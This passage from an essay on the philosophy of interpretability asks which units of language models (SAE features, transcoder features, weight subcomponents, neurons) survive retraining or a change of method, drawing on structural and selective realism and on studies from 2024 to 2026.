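This is what a selective realist would expect. The method's success depends on the features that reappear when training starts afresh, and the features that vanish contributed little. In a second experiment that also supports this view, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of the features that reappeared least often did much worse, even worse than an SAE trained from scratch for the same short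 time.

However, usefulness and survival could also go together because of how SAEs learn, whatever the network is like. A feature that accounts for a lot of the activations has a large effect on the loss, so training will push some feature into that position from almost any start, while a feature that accounts for little may stay wherever the random start put it. This can't fully explain the link, since the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. But it makes the match between useful features and surviving features less surprising than the match between Fresnel's formulas and Maxwell's.

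Automatic descriptions of features partly meet Kyle Stanford's demand for a rule that identifies the lasting parts of a theory in advance. Descriptions of unstable features mostly concern the surface form of words, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy, without being told what the labels stood for.

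So one can often tell from a single dictionary which features would survive retraining. Maxwell had no similar way to tell whether the ether would survive a change of theory. But retraining is a much milder test than replacing the method, because it keeps the same assumptions, and repeating an ether calculation with the same assumptions would also have reproduced the ether.

### Does the region really return?

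A structural realist will be more interested in the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that although these features rarely recur individually, together they fill much the same part of the space in every run.

Their first piece of evidence is the effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors is spread over. They break the set down into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that says how far the vectors extend along it. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then

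effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three equal shares give an effective rank of 3. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9, because most of the set lies along one direction.

In sets of equal size, the stable features had an effective rank of about 620 out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 500, or about 450 for those that reappeared in at most 1% of runs. The unstable features are therefore more concentrated, but their effective rank is still 59 to 65% of the full dimension, so they are not confined to a small part of the space.

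The second piece of evidence comes from comparing runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take the r strongest directions of the unstable features in one run and measure how much of the squared length of another run's unstable features lies within the subspace they span. But a random subspace of the same dimension would also capture a lot. In three dimensions, a plane captures two thirds of a random vector's squared length on average, because each of the three perpendicular directions accounts for an equal share. Likewise, r random directions out of 768 capture r/768 on average, which is 60% when r is 461.

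For GPT-2, the baseline is how much of a run's unstable features its own strongest directions capture. Directions borrowed from another run capture nearly as much. A run's own directions are the best possible ones, so this baseline is a ceiling, and the comparison shows that borrowing loses little. To know how much better the borrowed directions are than random ones, we would also need a random baseline, but Gerasimov and colleagues describe one only for their artificial data.

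The result is still informative. Since the singular values are uneven, the strongest directions must capture more than r/768, and so must borrowed directions that stay close to the ceiling. A comparison at a low rank would be most useful, because random directions capture little there (only 10% at r = 77, for example). It would also help to know how well the *stable* features' strongest directions capture the unstable ones, since any SAE will tend to put its features along the directions in which GPT-2's activations vary most.

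In a third test, which has a better contrast built in, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell unstable features from all the others by their directions, then applied it to a different run. Its F1 score was about 0.7, nearly the same as on the original run. If a tenth of the features are unstable, labelling every feature as unstable would score only about 0.2. This is good evidence that unstable features tend to lie in a recognisable part of the space, but it isn't quite evidence for a shared subspace, because a linear classifier divides the space into two sides and a subspace extends equally far in opposite directions.

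Even a well-supported region would only be a larger unit. It would support structural realism only if some relations recurred with it, such as the angles between the unstable features or their tendency to be active together. The tests above compare regions and do not test whether those relations recur.

In their artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 20 directions in a plane and 80 across the whole space. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but not the 20 directions in it. Failing to recover units therefore does not show that there is no fact about what they are, since here the researchers had planted them.

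They could recover some of the planted directions. They took examples on which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, subtracted what the stable features accounted for, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. This gave directions much closer to the planted ones. The procedure requires knowing how many directions to look for, so it isn't practical for real networks. But it shows that an SAE can miss units that exist, so unstable features aren't enough evidence for a structuralist to conclude that there are no definite units to know.

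### Concepts with more than one dimension

Perhaps no definite set of directions exists. Bricken and colleagues wondered in 2023 whether some features might be curved surfaces that no finite list of directions describes uniquely. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues develop this idea in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), where "manifold" means a curved shape with few dimensions. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, temperatures along a line and years along a helix.

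These shapes affect what the network does. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually along the temperature line, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. They did this without an SAE, so the result doesn't depend on any dictionary.

An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. A small group of features can span the plane that contains the circle, with the same features active all the way round, or each feature can cover one stretch of it. Both ways allow many equally good choices of features, because one can rotate the directions within the plane or shift the boundaries between stretches. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why different runs produce different dictionaries. The SAEs they trained fell between the two cases. To represent calendar years, many had some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and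 others for the decade.

They also compared SAEs of several types. The SAEs' directions matched poorly, but their activity matched well on inputs from a particular manifold. They conclude that "what is preserved across SAEs is not the features themselves" but the geometry the features encode together. This closely resembles Worrall's claim about light.

However, the method nearly guarantees this agreement. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its features must preserve their geometry, and for the main experiments they kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The smooth change in temperature words is better evidence for the geometry, but it is evidence about the network and doesn't show what survives from one dictionary to another.

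Another of their results is more useful to a structural realist because it could have come out differently. They took three features from each of three manifolds and tried to sort them back into their groups. They succeeded using measures of which features tend to be active together, but not using the cosines between the features' directions. Nine features is a small sample, but joint activity is probably a better starting point than angles for finding relations that survive a change of dictionary.

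It is unclear whether curved concepts explain the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues measured. Bhalla and colleagues present this explanation as a consequence of their geometry but don't test it by retraining SAEs from different starts. In GPT-2, the features that fail to reappear from run to run are mostly for word fragments, like "words starting with 'Div'", and nobody has yet shown that those lie on a curve. If the explanation were right, we would expect the unstable features to be those for colours, dates and temperatures, which vary continuously.

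## Transcoders and weight components, 2024 to 2026

An SAE can identify the features in a layer's activations, but it doesn't show how the network computed them. If one layer has a feature for Texas and a later layer has a feature for Austin, two SAEs could find both without showing whether the first led to the second. From 2024, researchers also tried to describe the computation, first by training simpler networks to imitate a layer and later by splitting the original network's weights into components.

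### Imitating a layer

Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. But it is trained to approximate an MLP block's output from the block's input, rather than to reconstruct the activation it receives, as an SAE does.

In the earlier example, a block of three neurons reads (2, 1) from the residual stream and adds (3, 2) to it. A transcoder could imitate this with one feature that has encoder weights (1, 1) and direction (1, 2/3), because 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 × (1, 2/3) = (3, 2). But on the input (1, 2), the block adds (4, 1) while this feature still gives (3, 2), so the transcoder needs more features to cover other inputs.

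Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda applied transcoders to language models in 2024. Transcoders make the links between features easy to calculate. Suppose each unit of one feature adds 2/3 to the second coordinate of the MLP block's output, and a feature in a later layer has encoder weights (0, 3). Each unit of the first feature then adds 2/3 × 3 = 2 to the later feature's weighted sum. If we ignore normalisation and attention, this number is the same for every input. SAE features on either side of an MLP block have no fixed link of this kind, because a neuron's response to one feature depends on its other inputs.

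Each feature in a per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the predicted word.

The links between features can be informative even when the features' descriptions are not. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two cross-layer transcoder features that both seemed to be about the colour green. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was linked mainly to later features for hex codes, the numbers programmers use for colours. Inhibiting it changed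 the answer when the question was about the hex value of green.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer to a particular prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The score was 0.457 when Claude saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features linked to each one. This is a modest gain on a small sample, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. Still, structural realists need this kind of evidence, because it suggests that the links between features help predict what the features do. The experiment does not show whether a second dictionary would have the same links.

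### Good predictions by another route

A transcoder can help predict a network's output without imitating its layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLP blocks of a small language model with transcoders and trained them to preserve the model's final predictions. In one version, each transcoder received the residual stream as the original network computes it, while in another it received a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

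When tested the way they were trained, the best transcoders of the first kind raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.18, and the best of the second kind by 0.32. When Bushnaq and colleagues swapped the tests, the first kind raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 and the second by 1.6 to 2.2. Transcoders that computed the same thing as the original blocks would have done about equally well on both tests. Those trained with errors had learned to compensate for them, which the original network never has to do. This is another case where a method succeeds without finding the network's parts.

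Transcoders that were each trained alone to preserve the predictions of an otherwise intact network raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when used one at a time, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together. Transcoders are usually trained instead to match the output of their own block, which should keep them closer to the original computation, but small errors still add up.

### Comparing transcoders with SAEs

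We can test whether SAE features survive the change to transcoders by training an SAE and a transcoder on the same part of a network. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) did this in *Weights Read and Write Features* for one weight matrix in each of three models. They trained a transcoder to imitate the matrix and a separate SAE on the matrix's output. They then formed 200 pairs, each with a transcoder component and the SAE feature it appeared to affect most.

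A language model compared the texts that activated the two members of each pair, giving 3 points for similar meanings, 2 for uncertain cases and 1 for different meanings. Cao and colleagues subtracted the average score of random pairs, so the result could be at most 2. It was 0.94 for GPT-2, 0.64 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.27 for Gemma 2 2B. So some meanings carried over, though not many in Gemma.

They also tested causal links by choosing an SAE feature and deleting from the weight matrix the transcoder components that seemed to affect it most. They then measured how much that feature changed relative to the others. Depending on the model, these deletions were 2.5 to 4.3 times as selective as deleting random components. A component found by one method can therefore have a fairly specific effect on a feature found by the other.

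Both methods learn to reproduce the same outputs, so some agreement is likely whatever the network is like. The test also uses only the most closely related pairs, so it can't measure what share of the SAE's dictionary has a counterpart. A structural realist would most want to compare how the features are grouped, but the test doesn't do this. Two features that are close together or often active together in the SAE might be unrelated in the transcoder.

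### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into a sum of pieces instead of replacing the layer. The aim is to find pieces that are each unnecessary on most inputs.

The attribution-based version, from early 2025, used attributions to estimate which pieces of the network mattered on each input. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so storing a hundred pieces took as much memory as a hundred networks. The stochastic version, from later that year, used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing them at random. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, these changes reduced the computing resources needed and made the results less sensitive to the method's settings. Researchers tried both versions mostly on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published an adversarial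 version, VPD, and used it to decompose a complete language model.

VPD's pieces, called subcomponents, are rank-one matrices. Each reads its input along one direction and writes the result along another. For example, a subcomponent that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (2, 1) turns the input (3, 5) into 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). One that reads along (0, 1) and writes along (0, 3) turns the same input into 5 × (0, 3) = (0, 15). Their sum is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), which turns (3, 5) into (6, 18). On the input (3, 0), the second subcomponent contributes nothing, so removing it there wouldn't change the output.

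Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix takes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- The output stays the same whichever of the unneeded pieces one removes, in any combination, wholly or partly.
- Each piece is simple. Besides keeping every piece at rank one, training penalises pieces that many inputs need, so that a piece doing two unrelated jobs tends to break in two.

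To decide what an input needs, VPD trains a second network that looks at the activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that one can remove it. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here g is the causal importance and r is any number from 0 to 1. The mask is always 1 when g is 1, and can be anything from 0 to 1 when g is 0. With g = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.625. The stochastic version picks r at random. VPD does this too, but it also uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the predictions as bad as possible. The decomposition has to keep the predictions accurate under both the random and the adversarial values.

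The words "in any combination" matter because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 4 to a word's score and another subtracts 4, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unneeded subcomponents at once could wrongly count these two among them. The rule also discourages the feature splitting seen in SAEs. Suppose ten narrow subcomponents could each do the whole job of a single general one, and only one of the ten is marked as needed in any given context. When the masks turn the other nine back on, the output may be up to ten times too large.

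### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 had an average causal importance above one in a million, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token position. The first layer used 3,709 subcomponents and the second used 848.

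These 9,972 rank-one pieces can't make up all of the weights. Their sum can have a rank of at most 9,972, while the matrices can have a rank of up to 768 each, or 18,432 in total. If the matrices have full rank or close to it, as trained matrices usually do, much of their content must belong to pieces that are needed for hardly any input.

How well the decomposition works depends on what happens to the unneeded subcomponents. The last column of the table shows how far through training the original model was when its loss was equally high.

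| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Removing everything VPD classifies as unneeded raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the network had reached after 12% of its training. However, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a very large SAE left that model at about 10% on the same measure, while VPD replaced nearly the whole network.

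The adversary did much more damage. The measure of damage is the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions, which is 0 if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to adjust the masks, 3.8 with 80 steps, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. So some ways of removing supposedly unneeded parts nearly wreck the model.

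Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too much to ask. Suppose 100 circuits that an input doesn't need each add noise of either 0.01 or −0.01. Together they typically shift the result by about 0.1. An adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a shift of around 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, even though no single circuit matters. To limit this, the researchers made the adversary use the same settings for all 128 passages in a test batch. That makes noise a less convincing explanation for the damage at 160 steps, although an adversary with nearly 39,000 adjustable settings still has some room to exploit it. The researchers accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

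### Heads and circuits

VPD differs most from older units in how it treats attention. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from an earlier one, then uses their dot product to determine how much to attend to the earlier token. One head in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers usually call this a previous-token head and treat it as one part.

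Bushnaq and colleagues instead found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that favour recent tokens in several heads at once. The model needs each of them on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others had very little effect. Another pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "seems", and works mainly in one head and slightly in a second. The head is therefore a reasonable unit for describing some behaviours but not others. The tendency to attend to recent tokens survives the change from heads to subcomponents, as expected, because researchers can measure it without dividing up the weights.

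Circuits made of subcomponents can also give neat but misleading explanations. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched, without an adversary, for a small set of subcomponents that would still predict "her", and found six. Four carry information about being female forward from "princess", and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and the model also gives the right answer for "The lady lost".

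But when an adversary controls the other subcomponents, the probability drops below 0.0005. Searching with an adversary from the start produced a graph of 150 subcomponents, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Ninety-five of those subcomponents also appeared at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown". The six-part circuit predicts the answer, even on a new sentence, but it leaves out most of what suppresses other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many circuits in earlier work have the same fault.

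### Pieces that need not add up

VPD's first requirement depends on weight linearity, the assumption that the weights of a network's separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the whole network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Chris Olah and others questioned this assumption in 2025.

In the triangle from the toy model of superposition, the features A, B and C lie at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions. Suppose the next matrix, with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), makes everything five times larger. It seems natural to describe this with three pieces, each of which reads one feature and writes five times as much of it. A transcoder can do this. If only A is present, the transcoder's ReLU removes the false readings for B and C, which leaves the correct output, 5 × A.

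But the original matrix has no such ReLU, and the three pieces add up to a matrix with rows (7.5, 0) and (0, 7.5), which is 1.5 times the original. Shrinking each piece by a third corrects the sum, but then A's own piece turns A into only 3.33 × A, and the rest has to come from the pieces for B and C. So the pieces can't add up to the original matrix if each one alone produces the full output for A, B or C.

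No edit can also make the matrix stop enlarging A while still enlarging B and C. A, B and C add up to zero, so A equals −(B + C), and any matrix that makes B and C five times larger does the same to A. In the transcoder, deleting the feature for A has this effect. The transcoder's description of this layer therefore can't be translated into parts of the weights, although it gives the right output whenever one feature is present.

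Both descriptions could be right, because A may be a real feature of the activations without having any weights of its own. Cao and colleagues show that one can treat a transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition if the pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix. Each feature is then a rank-one piece that switches on when its reading is positive. This puts the two methods in the same mathematical form, but it doesn't guarantee that they find corresponding parts.

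If VPD had met all its requirements on a real language model, that would have been good evidence for weight linearity in that model. The adversary's success doesn't settle whether weight linearity holds, because a false assumption, noise or imperfect training could have caused it.

### The same number of different parts

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. They counted a subcomponent as used if it activated at least once per million tokens, a stricter criterion than the one that gave nearly 10,000. About 6,500 to 7,000 were used in every run, although the number available varied eightfold. By contrast, transcoders with 32,000 features instead of 4,000 used nearly all the additional features.

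This supports realism about units better than anything in the record of SAEs, where the number of features depends largely on how many the researcher asks for. If a method could use eight times as many subcomponents and doesn't, the limit probably comes partly from the network. Although the count doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, it does depend on how strongly the researcher penalizes frequently needed subcomponents. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, too weak a penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings.

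The number of parts in a weight matrix can be fixed even when the parts themselves are not. For example, the two-by-two matrix that multiplies every vector by five is the sum of two rank-one matrices, one for each of two perpendicular directions, and any perpendicular pair works. Which pair a decomposition method finds can therefore depend on its random initialization.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from five random starts to see whether its parts recur. For each part, they found the closest match in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 features.

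| Parts compared | Training goal | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder features | Each block's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | Each block's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder features | Final prediction | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | Final prediction | 0.35 |
| VPD reading directions | Final prediction | 0.52 |
| VPD writing directions | Final prediction | 0.48 |
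| Whole VPD subcomponents | Final prediction | 0.28 |
| Groups of VPD subcomponents | Final prediction | 0.32 |

For whole subcomponents the match is only 0.28. This is well above the 0.01 that VPD gives before any training, so some structure recurs, but most subcomponents clearly don't recur intact. Comparing whole subcomponents is a harder test than comparing single directions, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their reading and writing directions. Two subcomponents that match at 0.8 in both directions would score only 0.64. Even the separate directions, though, match less well than the features of ordinary transcoders.

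The training goal seems to explain much of this. When transcoders also have to preserve the final prediction, their features recur slightly less often than VPD's directions. There may be many ways to reach the same prediction, and training only for the prediction doesn't favor one over another. The transcoders' 0.81 may also be partly due to their small dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAE features recur less as dictionaries grow.

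These averages also weaken a result that seems to confirm the steady count. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57.0% of per-layer transcoder features when the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that VPD avoids splitting, but the percentage could also be low because VPD's subcomponents match poorly between runs, and any without a close match can't be counted as split.

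Ordinary transcoder features recur fairly well, but their number depends on the dictionary, whereas VPD finds a steady number of parts but different ones each time. A realist about units would want the same method to find recurring units and a steady number of them.

This gives structural realists little support either. Newman argued that someone who knows only the abstract structure of the world knows no more than how many things it contains, and a steady count of changing parts is close to that. If the subcomponents were arbitrary choices within larger, stable groups, like the perpendicular pairs above, comparing groups should have given much better matches, but it raised the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune the grouping carefully, so a better procedure might improve the matches further. They also doubt that there is a single correct set of parts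 and think there may be a range of equally good ones.

### Larger models and an older circuit

VPD's results may not extend to larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD about as interpretable as ordinary transcoders on the 67-million-parameter model. Cao and colleagues later tested how interpretable VPD's subcomponents are in other models by asking a language model to pick the odd one out from five texts, four that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't. It picked correctly 37% of the time for subcomponents from GPT-2, 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, while guessing would be right 20% of the time.

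Poor tuning may be part of the reason. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the sparsity penalty usually needs a lot of adjustment for each new model, and Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three. But their conclusions didn't change when they tried a version that adjusts the penalty automatically. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to use parameter decomposition with less compute, by looking only for the parts that process a chosen kind of text.

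Cao and colleagues propose a method that learns activation features and weight components together, with each component active exactly when its feature is. On Qwen, the method scored 57% on the odd-one-out test. They also used it to re-examine a circuit that Kevin Wang and others had described in 2022 in terms of attention heads. That circuit lets GPT-2 complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name.

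Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices without training on this circuit. They found a component for repeated names in a head that Wang's group had already identified as detecting them. They found another component with a related function in a head that attends to what followed a token's previous occurrence. Both were among the strongest contributors to the components of a head that steers attention away from "John". Deleting two components from that head's weights largely removed its usual attention pattern. The units had changed from heads to much smaller pieces of weight, but the causal links ran in the same order.

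This is the evidence from transcoders and weight components that comes closest to what Worrall described. The links are specific, earlier researchers had already stated them, and deleting parts of the weights confirmed one of them. But Cao and colleagues knew which heads to look in. Heads also pass information to one another however their weights are divided, so any accurate division should show the same information passing between them. A harder test would be to take a behaviour nobody has studied, decompose the network twice from different random starts, and check whether the links match even where the parts differ.

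## Neurons again, 2026

In 2023 single neurons looked like a poor unit for explaining language models. Cammarata recalls two of the figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Several groups went back to neurons in 2026 and got much better results. They had newer models and better tools, but some had also changed what they asked about a neuron.

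### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier comparisons between SAE features and neurons often used the coordinates of an MLP block's output as the neuron baseline. This was the wrong baseline, because those are coordinates of the residual stream, where no direction is special. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used the outputs of the nonlinear step, before the output weights combine them.

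They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers", and measured how much higher it scored the right form of the verb than the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons that matter and 40 more to test them. The test leaves the chosen neurons alone and sets all the others to their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the score gap that remains, measured from a baseline in which every neuron is set to its average. If "are" scores 6 points above "is" in the full model, 1 point above in the baseline, and 5 points above with only the chosen neurons left alone, faithfulness is (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8.

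Switching from block outputs to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap to SAE features. Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. Bushnaq and colleagues later showed that a small circuit can give the right answer and still leave out most of what suppresses the wrong ones. Arora and colleagues had partly guarded against this by also running the reverse test. When they set only the chosen neurons to their averages, the verb preference nearly disappeared.

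Their second experiment is more relevant to Worrall. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced the same question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with a large effect, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Anthropic researchers had found the same groups in a different model, using transcoder features instead of neurons. For every group except "state", scaling the activations up or down changed the answer in the way the group's label suggests. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

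Some structure carried over from transcoders to neurons, but less than the six matching groups might suggest. Three correspond to words in the question and a fourth to the answer, so almost any account of the model would include them. Only Texas and "say a capital" had to be discovered. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing the earlier result. Still, the neurons might not have shown a Texas step at all, since a model could in principle link Dallas to Austin directly.

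### Transcoder features that match neurons

The comparison can also start from the transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined which features of 13 published transcoders survive the change to neurons.

The neurons in these models are slightly more complicated than the ones described so far, because each computes two weighted sums. The neuron passes the first sum, called the gate, through a smoothed version of ReLU, then multiplies the result by the second sum to get its activation. If the gate is 3 and the second sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second sum is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds its output weights with the opposite sign. If the gate is −3, the activation is close to zero in both cases. Because strong activations can have either sign, researchers now often treat a neuron as two units,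 which Cammarata calls its poles.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58 to 83% of all activations.

They then trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both members of a pair. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

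| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Share of these that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that even the largest dictionary has only about 22,000 recurring features, close to the layer's 20,480 poles. That match is partly a coincidence, because fewer than half of the 22,000 are neuron features. The last two columns are more impressive, because they show that features matching a neuron nearly always recur, while other features rarely do.

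Neuron features also account for most of the transcoder's similarity to the original block. When the researchers compared how the two respond to small changes in their input, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features. Gerasimov and colleagues had found a similar link between usefulness and survival in SAEs, but only across retraining. Here the useful features survive a change of unit, which is a harder test and good evidence for selective realism.

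A transcoder is trained to copy a sum of neurons, but it is given only the block's input and output, so it need not end up copying the neurons themselves. In early layers it mostly finds something else. Some of the features that don't copy neurons also pick out things that no neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about three quarters of them, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in the text that activated it most; the figure for neurons was close to zero. To translate the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that each respond to several things, while some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean signal for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations.

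### What one neuron does

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

The offshoots come from a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

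Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one could call that one job or three. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, an ICML 2026 paper, lists five tests researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, such as whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs or has a short description, and notes that a unit can pass one and fail another. The paper argues that only two of them define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at a level of detail that researchers must choose.

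A technical companion to the essay followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the prediction loss by 2.9%.

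That may be larger than it sounds. For the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 2.9% rise would take the loss from 2.71 to 2.79, a level the model had reached between 27% and 82% of the way through training. Loss relates to training differently in a larger model, but a small percentage rise in loss can still correspond to a lot of learning.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it on a given text and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the texts by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

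AI research agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The descriptions also let a model simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the removed neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
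- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject, so a rough description is enough. The other two are harder to pass with a vague description.

Later that month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron's output weights are the same on every input, so we can study what they contribute to the next word. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't include the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts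 at once about 1% of the time or less.

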